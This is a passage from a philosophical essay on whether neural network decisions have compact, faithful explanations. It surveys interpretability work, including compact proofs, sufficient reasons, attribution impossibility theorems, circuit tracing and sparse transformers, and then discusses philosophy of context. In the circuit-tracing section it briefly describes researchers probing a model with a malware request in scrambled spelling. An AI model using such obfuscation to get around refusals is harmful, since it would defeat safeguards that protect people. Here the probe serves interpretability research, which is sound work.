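Step 2 is a demanding definition. The main problem is that "expert system" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it has to cover every possible set of readable rules, but in step 4 it covers only the systems that people built, mostly by interviewing specialists. Better rules could still exist even though those systems failed. In the soybean study, a computer found readable rules that diagnosed diseases far better than the ones the plant pathologist had been able to state.

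Some set of rules must match the model, because the network is itself a set of rules. The bank's small network consists entirely of simple arithmetic instructions that a person can read. Yampolskiy accepts that any network can be converted into a huge tree of "if" statements, which he calls readable but not understandable. If "human-readable" means only that a person can read each rule, step 5 is false. If it means that a person can understand all the rules together, Cheng needs a separate reason to think that no such set exists, although the proof was supposed to establish this.

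Cheng's conclusion is also stronger than the proof could support. Even if the six steps worked, they would show only that the rules don't capture some of a model's abilities, whereas Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are precisely the unexplainable ones. A model might have one valuable ability that nobody can put into rules and another that researchers can describe completely.

Cheng anticipates that machines might find the rules, and replies that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully describing itself. But the theorem is about statements that a formal system can't prove. It doesn't prevent a program from printing its own complete code, as some programs do. Cheng adds that if a larger system explained the model, someone would then have to explain the larger system. That isn't necessary, because people could test the proposed rules against the model without knowing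 how the larger system found them.

### Whether continuous coupling is out of reach

Cheng's second argument, which doesn't depend on the history, concerns Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force he has used, which depends on the previous angle. Cheng calls this "continuous coupling" and claims that no number of separate if-then rules can capture it. Language models supposedly work the same way, with billions of weights all influencing one another at once.

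Variables can depend on one another and still have a short description. The equations x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2 define each number in terms of the other, and only x = y = 2 satisfies both. Polanyi's rule for riding a bicycle also relates continuous quantities in one line. Cheng seems to concede part of this, writing that a thick enough manual could in theory list every branch of Cook Ding's skill. Later, however, Cheng says the same skill is impossible in principle to write down.

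The description of language models is also inaccurate. When a model produces a word, its weights are fixed and don't influence one another, and each layer calculates its activations from earlier ones in a definite order. The calculation is discrete too, since a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values and a computer processes such numbers by following discrete instructions. Cheng compares describing a model to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, where smaller tiles make the copy closer but never identical to the painting. A digital photograph would be a better comparison, because copying every pixel reproduces the picture exactly.

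A defender of Cheng could accept all this and say that it misses the point, which is that people can't describe the model in concepts they can reason with, even though a computer can run it. Those concepts are much coarser than 16-bit numbers, and the small differences they ignore might add up over many layers. Researchers also spent decades looking for readable rules for language and common sense, and programs became fluent only once they had billions of weights. If a short set of rules would do, someone should have come much closer to finding it.

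This argument is reasonable, and together with the mass of facts that models memorise, it makes a complete set of rules for a large language model that a person could learn unlikely to be found. But the argument now rests on length and past failures, so it doesn't show that such rules are impossible in principle, and Cheng explicitly denies that quantity is the obstacle. The past failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers mostly looked for rules by asking people, who can't state much of what they know.

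### Measuring an explanation by its length

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how far understanding a network can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small networks, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time.

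These networks work in a simple way. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number that is one smaller, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The network then copies whatever it is attending to.

Gross and colleagues used this account to prove that the networks' accuracy was at least a certain level, and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it took. The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the network's structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention grows with the size of a number, so they can group many small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

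| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the network made the proof millions of times shorter but weakened the guarantee. The guarantee was stronger for networks that the simplified account fitted more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading how accurate and simple such explanations are.

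The short proofs give looser bounds mostly because of small irregularities in the weights, which Gross and colleagues call "structureless noise". In practice these irregularities do little harm, but nobody knows a short reason why they don't add up. A short proof therefore has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, and the assumed error can be far larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, readable reason exists, which would be a serious obstacle to compact proofs about larger networks.

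It is less of an obstacle to explanation. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" is a compact account of what these networks do, and it is faithful apart from small deviations. Premise 3 therefore fails for them unless a faithful account has to include the noise. However, these are toy networks, and most tasks don't have a one-line answer as theirs does.

Counting operations still doesn't measure how hard an account is for a person to follow. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to include this by adding two costs:

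length of explanation = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe a network's parts and how they fit together. The interpretation cost is the number needed to connect those parts with concepts a person already has. A shorter description of a network improves the explanation only if it lowers the representation cost by more than it raises the interpretation cost. AlphaZero's training program would have a very low representation cost but an enormous interpretation cost.

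Gauderis and colleagues expect the two costs to fall together in many cases, because networks often solve tasks using regularities that people use too. They call this a conjecture, and their paper is theoretical and does not measure either cost for a real network. The interpretation cost would be especially hard to measure because it depends on the reader. A regulator who works with loans every day would immediately recognise a part of the network that compares debt with income. The applicant might need a paragraph about it first, so her explanation of the same network would be longer than the regulator's.

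## Whether a single decision has a compact account

The applicant whom the first bank refused asked about one decision, so the answer need not cover what the network would do with applicants very unlike her. According to premise 3, even an account of that one decision can't be both faithful and much shorter than the network.

### Facts that settle a decision

One kind of short account is a *sufficient reason*, a set of facts about the input that fixes the output whatever the other facts are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses software to reject papers. An author might learn that the software rejected her paper because it had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that it would reject any paper with both features.

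The decisions of the three-input loan network have reasons of this kind. Its score is −3x₁ + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃, where the inputs stand for debts, a high income and self-employment. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose score isn't negative. A salaried applicant with debts and no high income scores −3, so the bank refuses her. "You have debts and your income isn't high" is a sufficient reason, because she would also score −3 if she were self-employed. Neither fact is enough alone, since the bank lends to people who have debts and a high income, and to people who have neither.

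This account is short and has no exceptions, although the effect of debt in this network ranges from −3 to +2. Premise 1 can therefore be true of a network even when many of its decisions have simple sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason shows which facts were enough to determine the decision, but not how the network calculated it, because any other network that made the same decisions would have the same sufficient reasons.

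A decision can also have several sufficient reasons. For someone with a high income and no debts, either fact alone guarantees the loan. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, combine all of a decision's sufficient reasons into its "complete reason", which here is "no debts or a high income". They also use reasons to look for bias, meaning decisions that depend on protected facts, and a regulator could do the same for sex. If every sufficient reason for refusing a woman includes her sex, the other facts alone don't guarantee the refusal, so the bank would have lent to an otherwise identical man.

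Some decisions have no short sufficient reason. Suppose a bank asks 20 yes-or-no questions and tosses a coin to set its decision for each possible set of answers. Three answers can be left out only if the seven other ways of filling them in give the same decision, which has a chance of 1 in 128. There are 1,140 ways to choose three answers, so at least one choice usually works. Leaving out four requires 15 other combinations to give the same decision, a chance of 1 in 32,768, and there are only 4,845 ways to choose four. The smallest sufficient reason will usually contain 17 of the 20 answers.

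But a decision without a short sufficient reason may still have a compact account. Imagine a network that approves a proposal if most of 1,001 people vote for it. If 600 do, the smallest sufficient reason lists 501 of them by name. "More than half voted for it" is much shorter and just as exact.

### How hard such reasons are to find

Even when a short sufficient reason exists, finding it may take too long. Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer questions about three kinds of model. In the table, "fast" means that some method can always answer the question in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. They also think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would be hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete ones instantly.

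| Question about one decision | Scorecard | Decision tree | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts would have to change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

With a scorecard, someone can rank the applicant's facts by how strongly each one favoured the decision, then take them from the top until the rest could not reverse it. This doesn't work for a network, because the importance of each fact depends on the others. With 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 75 million sets of five that might settle the decision. Each set leaves 95 facts open, with about 4 × 10²⁸ possible combinations, and one combination that reverses the decision is enough to rule the set out.

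The proofs for networks rely on the fact that ReLU units can imitate any logic circuit. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is active only if both inputs are 1. Someone can therefore build a network that contains a hard puzzle, so a fast method for explaining every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and a network that a bank trained on past loans may contain no such puzzle. Barceló and colleagues say a better analysis would identify what makes a model hard to interpret in practice. They assume that all inputs and outputs are yes or no, and don't claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability.

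As the decision-tree column shows, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to interpret because anyone can follow the branches that led to a decision. If that made a decision unexplainable, the decisions of ordinary flow charts would be unexplainable too. This is a good reason not to read these results as proof of unexplainability.

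One could hope to make the search easier by allowing a few exceptions. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, look for a set S of facts that fixes the output with a probability of at least δ:

P(output stays the same | the facts in S stay the same) ≥ δ

Allowing rare exceptions can make an account much shorter. Suppose a bank asks 20 yes-or-no questions and refuses everyone who answers yes to the first two, apart from 50 applicants whom it accepts for no discernible reason. An exact sufficient reason for a refusal must include enough further answers to rule out all 50. But the first two answers alone predict the decision correctly for at least 99.98 percent of the 262,144 sets of answers that include them.

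Wäldchen and colleagues prove that finding the smallest such set is even harder in the worst case. Unless NP-complete problems turn out to have fast solutions, no fast method can even guarantee a set of roughly the right size. Such a method might return hundreds of facts where one would be enough. Their proof assumes that every combination of the remaining facts is equally likely. This is unrealistic for loans, because an applicant who is 19 and has worked for 30 years would be as likely as any other.

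Checking a proposed set is much easier in practice. An auditor can keep the facts in the set fixed, choose the others at random a few thousand times, and count how often the decision changes. She can also find a set by starting with all the facts and dropping them one at a time, keeping any whose removal changes the decision too often. The resulting list may not be the shortest, but the applicant only needs one short enough to read.

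### What attribution methods can't tell

Attribution methods give each input one number. Two of the best known are SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which moves from a baseline input to the real one in small steps and adds up how much each input changed the output along the way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some common questions these numbers can be no more useful than a guess.

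Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Here f is the network, x is the input, and each φ is the number for one of the p inputs. A method is *linear* if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions of each input, the method gives each input the number it would get from its own function alone. Both properties sound desirable, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them.

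For example, a network whose only input is income might estimate a 0.11 chance of repayment at the baseline, an income of zero, and 0.41 at our applicant's 45,000 dollars. Completeness alone then requires that income get an attribution of +0.30. The attribution would be the same whether the estimate rose steadily from 0.11 to 0.41 and kept rising, or climbed to 0.50 at 40,000 dollars and then fell by 0.09 with every further 5,000. In the second case, a raise to 50,000 would reduce her estimated chance to 0.32. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether earning more would help her.

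Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen for any input and any such method. They keep the network's behaviour near the applicant as it is and change its behaviour far away from her until the attribution takes whatever value they like. Now suppose a user sees only the attributions and has to judge whether a higher income would raise or lower the output. Call her lowest success rate on networks where it would lower the output her *sensitivity*, and her lowest success rate on networks where it would raise it her *specificity*. The theorem says that

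specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who tosses a coin is right half the time about both kinds of network, and no rule for reading attributions can do better on both. If the user is right at least 80 percent of the time about every network of the first kind, she is right at most about 20 percent of the time about some networks of the second kind.

The proof needs inputs that can vary continuously near the applicant, and a baseline that includes cases further away. It also assumes that the network could take a wide range of shapes, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size but not of scorecards, where attributions work well. Training might produce only networks on which attributions are informative, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets and checked the attributions for 20 inputs per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients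 performed close to guessing. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the input sometimes did better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

Ranking inputs by importance is also harder when they are correlated. Suppose income and rent nearly always rise together, and a bank trains two equally accurate networks, one of which relies on income and the other on rent. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to change between them, and one that calls the two inputs equal is incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. This matters to a bank that retrains its network every month and wants its explanations to stay the same. But it doesn't prevent the bank from explaining a decision by one particular network, because the explanation should change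 if the network does.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that assigning one number to each input fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but proves that assigning numbers to whole groups of inputs can succeed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network many times to find out. For the applicant with one input, this gives "a raise to 50,000 would reduce your chance to 0.32". That sentence is short and exactly true, so the theorem rules out a popular way of summarising decisions but not other short accounts.

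### Tracing one answer through a language model

Running a network with different inputs shows what a decision depends on, but not the steps in between. In 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing those steps in language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features affected which others as the model chose one word. (Strictly, the model chooses a *token*, a word or a fragment of one.) The method has several steps:

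1. Researchers train a second set of units, called features, to do the work of the model's ordinary units. Training rewards the features for reproducing the original units' output and for staying inactive most of the time. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.
2. They run one prompt through the model and note which features are active. The features never reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference. They also hold attention fixed at the values it had for this prompt.
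3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They remove the features and connections that made little difference to the output, and group similar features by hand.
5. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The third step works because the prompt is fixed. In the loan network, the effect of debt varies from applicant to applicant, but for someone with a high income and a salaried job it is +2. Similarly, once the researchers hold attention fixed, the contributions of earlier features to a later one add up. The graph therefore handles interactions by describing one prompt at a time, and the description may not apply to another prompt.

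Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows that the model uses two routes. In one, it first works out that Dallas is in Texas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that prepare the model to name a capital, and these and the Texas features together lead to "Austin". The other route is a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

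The researchers then tested this account on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. The features for naming a capital hardly changed. When the researchers suppressed those instead, the model continued with something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the step through Texas is real, because a model that only used the shortcut would still have answered "Austin".

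### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes and warn that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

Part of the loss comes from the features. When features replaced the original units in an 18-layer test model, without error nodes, the most likely next token matched the original model's for only half of the test prompts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features' output differed from the original units' output by about 22 percent on a standard measure of error. Error nodes fill this gap in the graph, but nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The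 model refused, and the graph couldn't show what prompted the refusal.

Making a graph short enough to read loses more. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the graph for a single prompt asking for an acronym to different sizes. They measured completeness as the share of the input to the graph's important parts that comes from features still in the graph.

| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness |
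|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A diagram with 27 parts leaves out over 40 percent of what the measure counts for this input. The table supports a weak form of premise 3, since every shorter account of this prompt was also less complete. But the short accounts still had some value, because the 27 parts are a tiny fraction of the network and cover more than half of what the measure counts.

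Fixing attention also hides part of the calculation, sometimes the most important part. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year the Second World War ended and offered three dates, of which 1945 was option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature that marks the correct answer was active near that option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information travels through attention. Researchers have since extended the method to show which pairs of features cause the model to attend to a word, which can help fill this gap.

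The features may also reproduce the right activations through a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same changes in the model and in its replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. A graph can therefore be right about the main steps and wrong about the details, which is why the experiments on the original model matter so much.

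Each graph also covers just one token, whereas a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds. Sometimes, though, a single graph explains a longer stretch of text. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and suppressing them there changed how that line ended. So one short statement, that the model chose its rhyme in advance, explains much of the second line. The researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined, and a rhyme is a much simpler goal than the point of a long argument.

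### Networks trained to be readable

Attribution graphs are an attempt to simplify a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained simpler networks from the start. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

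They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every activation outside the circuit held at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. When they removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance got much worse, which suggests that the network used the circuit.

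The circuit for quotation marks has a compact description. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, so the model produces the matching mark. Experiments confirm each part of this description.

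Gao and colleagues put their explanation of a circuit for closing brackets to a harder test. Python lists can contain other lists, and the model has to detect whether it is inside an inner one. It does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average and predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake nobody had noticed is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting answers already known.

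For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas ordinary language models have billions. They call sparse networks extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such networks are unlikely ever to match the best models. They hand-picked the three circuits they studied because those looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

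*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights in the same kind of network. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. This suggests that ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because of how people train them, and that the difficulty isn't inherent in learning from examples. It doesn't show that anyone could make an existing chatbot interpretable. Gao and colleagues have tried to do so by training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one and translating between their activations, but they describe the results as preliminary.

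### Difficult or impossible

Researchers draw different conclusions from this record. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that language models are complex systems, which are hard to explain part by part, and that research should start from larger patterns instead. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to narrower aims it could test. Dario Amodei, who is far more optimistic, wrote in 2025 that Anthropic wanted its methods to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

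They disagree less about premise 3 than it seems. A method could detect most problems without explaining any decision in full. DeepMind changed its aim based on a judgement about which research is worth the effort, and a team can give up on an achievable goal because it is too slow or not useful enough. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to premise 3, but they argue against only one kind of account. Nobody can explain a storm by following each molecule of air, but a forecaster can explain it in a few sentences about pressure and temperature. If language models are like storms, their decisions may have compact accounts in terms that researchers haven't found yet.

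Premise 3 is false as a claim about every decision of every network, because the loan network and the quotation-mark circuit are counterexamples. It might still be true of the complicated decisions of large models, such as whether an essay is persuasive. The evidence doesn't settle this, because a decision would produce a graph full of error nodes whether it had no compact account or had a simple one that the current features don't capture. The prompts that gave no satisfying insight could be either kind of case.

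The proofs don't fill this gap. Barceló and Wäldchen and their colleagues show that finding the shortest account can take too long, which presupposes that one exists. To prove that a short account is impossible, someone would have to show that a particular trained network makes a decision for which every faithful account is long, and none of these results does that. The best available evidence is whether accounts keep improving as the tools improve. Ameisen and colleagues found that graphs became more complete as they added features, but that each increase helped less than the one before. We would expect this if part of every decision had a short account and the rest consisted of many small effects, but it would also happen if features were the wrong units to look for.

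## Arguments that context can never be fully stated

Even if the bank's engineers found a compact and faithful account of the refusal, it would be incomplete according to premise 4, because nobody can state the whole context of a decision. Philosophers and logicians defended similar claims long before language models existed, mostly about sentences, conversations and common sense.

People who have argued that context can never be fully stated didn't all mean the same thing. The list of relevant facts might be infinite, or finite but too long for anyone to write out. Somebody might write out the whole list but be unable to know that it was complete. Or stating the context might change it, so that the statement is no longer accurate.

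The difference matters because the argument concludes that context can't be fully stated even in principle. A list that is too long to write out, or that nobody can check, still exists. Even an infinite list can have a short description, as "every even number" describes infinitely many numbers.

### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wanted to store common sense in a computer as sentences of logic. In his 1989 draft *Reifying Context*, he tries to write a rule for using a boat. If a person is in a boat at one point on the shore, another point lies on the same body of water, and the boat can navigate that water, then propelling the boat to the second point will get it there.

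The rule fails if the boat has a leak. Someone can add "the boat doesn't leak", but it will also fail if there are no oars, or if a rope still ties the boat to the jetty. McCarthy thought that a critic could always invent another such circumstance. Researchers call this the *qualification problem*, and as an argument it runs like this:

1. A rule that says an action will succeed holds only under certain conditions.
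2. For any finite list of conditions, someone can describe a case in which all of them hold and the action still fails.
3. So no finite list of conditions guarantees that the action will succeed.

Step 2 is convincing as long as the list contains only specific conditions like the oars and the rope. But a single general condition can rule out many problems at once. "The hull is intact" rules out infinitely many possible holes, and "nothing else goes wrong" covers every remaining problem, though it makes the rule nearly circular. McCarthy's rule includes a more useful version of this last condition, in which the program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless it has evidence to the contrary, and withdraws its conclusion if it is told of a leak. He doubted that this could deal with every exception, but it lets a program act on a rule whose exceptions nobody has listed.

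The argument also concerns predictions, whereas an explanation is about a decision already made. The loan officer might have decided differently if a fire alarm had gone off or a clerk had switched two files, but neither happened. A full record of what did happen that morning, with a note that nothing else did, would exclude both without mentioning either. So the qualification problem shows that someone who lists conditions one at a time can't know when she has finished, but a finite description might still cover them all.

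### McCarthy's logic of context

McCarthy's remedy was to let programs reason about contexts directly. The basic formula in McCarthy's *Notes on Formalizing Context* is

ist(c, p)

A proposition can be true relative to a context. "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories. In the context of American legal history, "Holmes" refers to a Supreme Court justice whose mother's maiden name was Jackson. The stories give no maiden name for the detective's mother, so in that context the question of what her maiden name was has no answer.

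A program can "enter" a context, reason there in short sentences that take the context's assumptions for granted, and then use the conclusion outside that context. Rules translate between contexts. For example, the US Air Force and General Electric might both keep lists of jet engine prices but make different assumptions about spare parts. A program could compare the prices using a rule that relates the two contexts.

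McCarthy calls some contexts "poor", meaning that someone can describe them completely. Examples are a small theory about stacked blocks and a river-crossing puzzle in which the players accept a fixed set of moves. Other contexts are "rich", such as that of a conversation, where the participants share so many assumptions that nobody can list them all. McCarthy says he only wants to state some facts about such a context. In an earlier draft, *Notes on Formalized Contexts* (1986), he writes that the full list may be infinite, but he doesn't prove that it is.

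McCarthy is firmer about a related claim, that no context is absolutely general. "The cat is on the mat" depends on which cat, which mat and when. He replaces it with a sentence about his youngest cat, his front door mat and 17:35 Pacific time on 12 July 1986. This sentence needs much less context, but the reader still has to know which John McCarthy he means. Adding his address would help only someone who knows how addresses work. Each clarification uses words that have their own conventions, so no sentence is free of context.

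Factual assumptions can also turn out to be too narrow. Boyle's law relates the volume of a gas to its pressure, and a program that treated it as universal would have to revise it once it found that temperature matters too. McCarthy wanted programs to be able to do this. A program that has asserted p can then assert that p is true in its present context, c₀, and drop one of the assumptions of c₀. The new statement belongs to a wider context, and the program can repeat the step from there without end. McCarthy calls this regress harmless, because a program can reason well at one level and needs the next only when an assumption causes a problem.

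His argument is sound, but it is about the context of a *statement*, and premise 4 is about the context of a *decision*. A reader of the sentence about the cat has to know who John McCarthy is, but the cat can lie on the mat even if nobody knows who he is. "Your income was 45,000 dollars" makes sense only to someone who knows what a dollar is, but the bank's network multiplies 4.5 by a weight, and nothing about the reader affects the result. Understanding an explanation always takes some background knowledge, but that knowledge need not have helped produce the decision.

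### The regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus thought that a regress of this kind was fatal to the programs of his day. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, uses the example of a knife. In a home it usually has to do with food, in a hospital with surgery and in a fight with violence. A program that detects a knife has to work out which of these situations it is dealing with. It can look for clues, but it has to know which clues are relevant, and that depends on the situation too. His argument has four steps:

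1. A fact has a definite significance only within a context.
2. A program can recognise a context only by picking out the facts that are relevant to it.
3. Which facts are relevant depends on a wider context.
4. So the program has to recognise a wider context first, and a still wider one before that, without end.

Dreyfus considered two ways of stopping the regress. The first was that some signals might always mean the same thing, as certain markings do to a stickleback, but he found no words or objects that work this way for adult humans. The second was that a programmer could write out a hierarchy of contexts by hand. She would then have to make explicit everything she takes for granted as a human being, and Dreyfus thought she would face infinitely many facts with no way to tell which mattered.

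The weak point is the word "first" in step 4. A program can settle what the facts mean and what the context is at the same time. Suppose it has detected a knife and a mask, and that it stores a number for how strongly each suggests each situation:

| Clue | Kitchen | Operating theatre | Street fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mask | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The knife alone suggests a kitchen, but the two clues together suggest an operating theatre, so the knife is probably a scalpel. The program didn't have to identify a wider context first. It would be wrong about actors in a hospital drama, and it might need more clues to avoid that mistake, but this doesn't mean it would need an endless series of wider contexts. Training can set such numbers without anyone listing what people take for granted, and language models combine far more clues in a similar way. Dreyfus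 was mainly attacking programs with handwritten rules. He said that psychologists did not yet understand enough to judge the prospects of a computer that learned like a child.

His own answer was that people never start from meaningless facts. They are always already in a situation, which they carry over from the moment before and update as things happen. He connected this with having a body and needs. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, agrees with much of the diagnosis but calls this solution "radically incomplete" from the standpoint of cognitive science, because it doesn't explain how any physical system could be in a situation in this way. Wheeler divides the problem into acting sensibly within a context and coping when an unlimited variety of new contexts can arise.

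His example of acting within a context is a female cricket looking for a mate. The eardrum nearer to a singing male vibrates more strongly, and she moves towards that side. The nerve cells between her ears and legs are tuned to the rhythm of her own species' song, so sounds with another rhythm don't set off the right movements. She therefore doesn't need a list of sounds to ignore or a description of the situation in which the song matters. Barbara Webb built a robot that works on this principle.

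A person or machine can therefore respond to context without first describing it, which greatly weakens Dreyfus's argument. The fact that they don't describe the context also isn't evidence that it can't be described. The cricket can't state what her behaviour depends on, but Webb stated it well enough to build a robot.

Wheeler admits that a collection of such special-purpose mechanisms wouldn't explain how people adapt to new kinds of situations. He suggests that this takes networks whose parts keep changing how the other parts work, though he says the evidence for this is far from decisive. If he is right, such a system would be hard to describe part by part, but because of the length and method of the description rather than because of a regress.

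### Coordinates for sentences

Philosophers of language ran into a similar problem when they tried to say exactly what makes a sentence true. "I am hungry" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, or true at noon and false at two. In formal theories of meaning, they therefore evaluated sentences relative to an *index*, a list of coordinates such as the speaker, the time and the place.

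The philosopher Max Cresswell doubted that anyone could complete the list of coordinates. To understand "the Master of this College", a listener has to know which college the speaker means, so the theory seems to need a college coordinate. He asked why it should not then also have coordinates for the country, the climate, the religion or the "previous drinks". What "she wants another" means, for example, may depend on what she has been drinking. Almost any feature of a situation could matter to some sentence, so a list adequate for every sentence would have to include almost everything.

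David Lewis replied by separating two things the index had been used for. In *Index, Context, and Content* (Lewis 1980), a context is the time, place and possible world in which someone says the sentence. It has countless features, but nobody has to list them, because the time, place and world determine them all. An index is still necessary because some words shift one feature and leave the rest alone. To evaluate "before I was born, it snowed here", one takes "it snows here", keeps the speaker and the place, and moves the time back to before the speaker's birth. Moving to a different context wouldn't work, because nobody speaks before being born. The index needs only the features that words can shift in this way. In a later postscript to *General Semantics*, Lewis thought it reasonable to hope for a short list of them "well before the end of inquiry".

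Lewis solved Cresswell's problem by pointing to a context instead of describing it. "The officer's desk at a quarter past ten on 3 March" picks out everything that was true there at that time, including the queue at the door and the officer's headache. That is enough for a theory of meaning, but it doesn't tell the applicant which of these things affected the decision.

Cresswell's joke also supports premise 4 less than it may appear to. His list has to cover every sentence anyone might say, but a single sentence needs far fewer coordinates. "She wants another", for example, will rarely depend on the climate. Likewise, an account of one decision needs to include only what that decision depended on, which is a much shorter list than one covering all possible decisions.

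### Derrida and the possibility of quotation

The broadest claim about context comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. In a talk he gave in Montreal, Derrida (1971), in *Signature, Event, Context*, set out to show that a context is "never absolutely determinable". His reasoning starts from writing:

1. Words can work as signs only if people can repeat them in the absence of the original writer, reader and intention.
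2. Anyone can therefore quote them in new surroundings, where they may do something different.
3. There is no limit to the number of such surroundings.
4. So no context fixes once and for all what the words do.

Derrida calls the property in step 1 *iterability*. Even a secret code that only two people know has it, because a third person could in principle work out the code after both have died. To illustrate step 2, he uses "green is or", which is nonsense as a statement but works as an example of bad grammar. The French, "le vert est ou", also sounds the same as a question about where the green has gone.

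Derrida was criticizing the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who had studied how people use words to do things, such as name a ship, make a bet or marry a couple. The words work only in the right circumstances. For example, the speaker must be the person appointed to name the ship, and someone must accept the bet. Derrida argued that Austin's theory depended on a context that someone could define exhaustively, including everything the speaker intended, and that no such context exists.

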